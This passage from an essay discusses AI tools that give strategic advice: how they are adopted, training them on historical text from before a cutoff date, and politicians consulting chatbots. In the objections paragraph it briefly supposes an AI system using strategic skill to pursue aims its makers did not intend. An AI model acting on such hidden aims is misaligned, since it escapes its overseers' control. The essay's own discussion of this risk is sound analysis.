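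Getting the tools adopted is a separate problem. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, and says a tool must suit a particular person inside the organisation who will risk their reputation on it. RAND's advice on bomber bases had such supporters in the Air Force, but its advice against targeting cities did not. The tools could also help someone plan to seize power, or give the richest users the best foresight if results keep improving with more computing. Forethought thinks the tools would do more good than harm if widely shared, but says this judgement is worth revisiting.

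There is also a case for deliberately training AI in strategy, which may otherwise lag behind skills that are easier to score. Developers could use resolved forecasts or history for this training. To use history, they could train a model only on text from before a certain date, then ask it what came next. For example, they could ask a model trained only on text from before October 1944 to advise Bush and Stimson on whether secrecy would hold back the Soviet Union. Keeping every trace of later knowledge out of the text is difficult, however, and because history ran only once, good advice may look bad because of luck.

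The main objection is that strategic skill is useful for almost any goal. A system that plans better for a government also plans better for a dictator, or for itself if it has aims its makers did not intend. TASTE's creator replies that a test of judgement in safety research should help safety more than AI development in general. That is plausible for a narrow test, but less so for broad strategic skill.

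### Do decision-makers use it?

Politicians consult AI. In March 2025 *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked the chatbot why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. That August the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used AI services for a second opinion, and critics complained that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. Payne writes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring how AI might support decisions in a crisis.

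None of this shows that AI advice has changed an important decision. A minister who asks a chatbot for background may be using it in place of a newspaper or an assistant's briefing. Better evidence would be a record of what the system advised, what officials had intended beforehand and what they then did. Historians have such records for Bush's memoranda and Schelling's Berlin paper because someone kept the documents. Few governments have said whether they will keep their leaders' conversations with AI.
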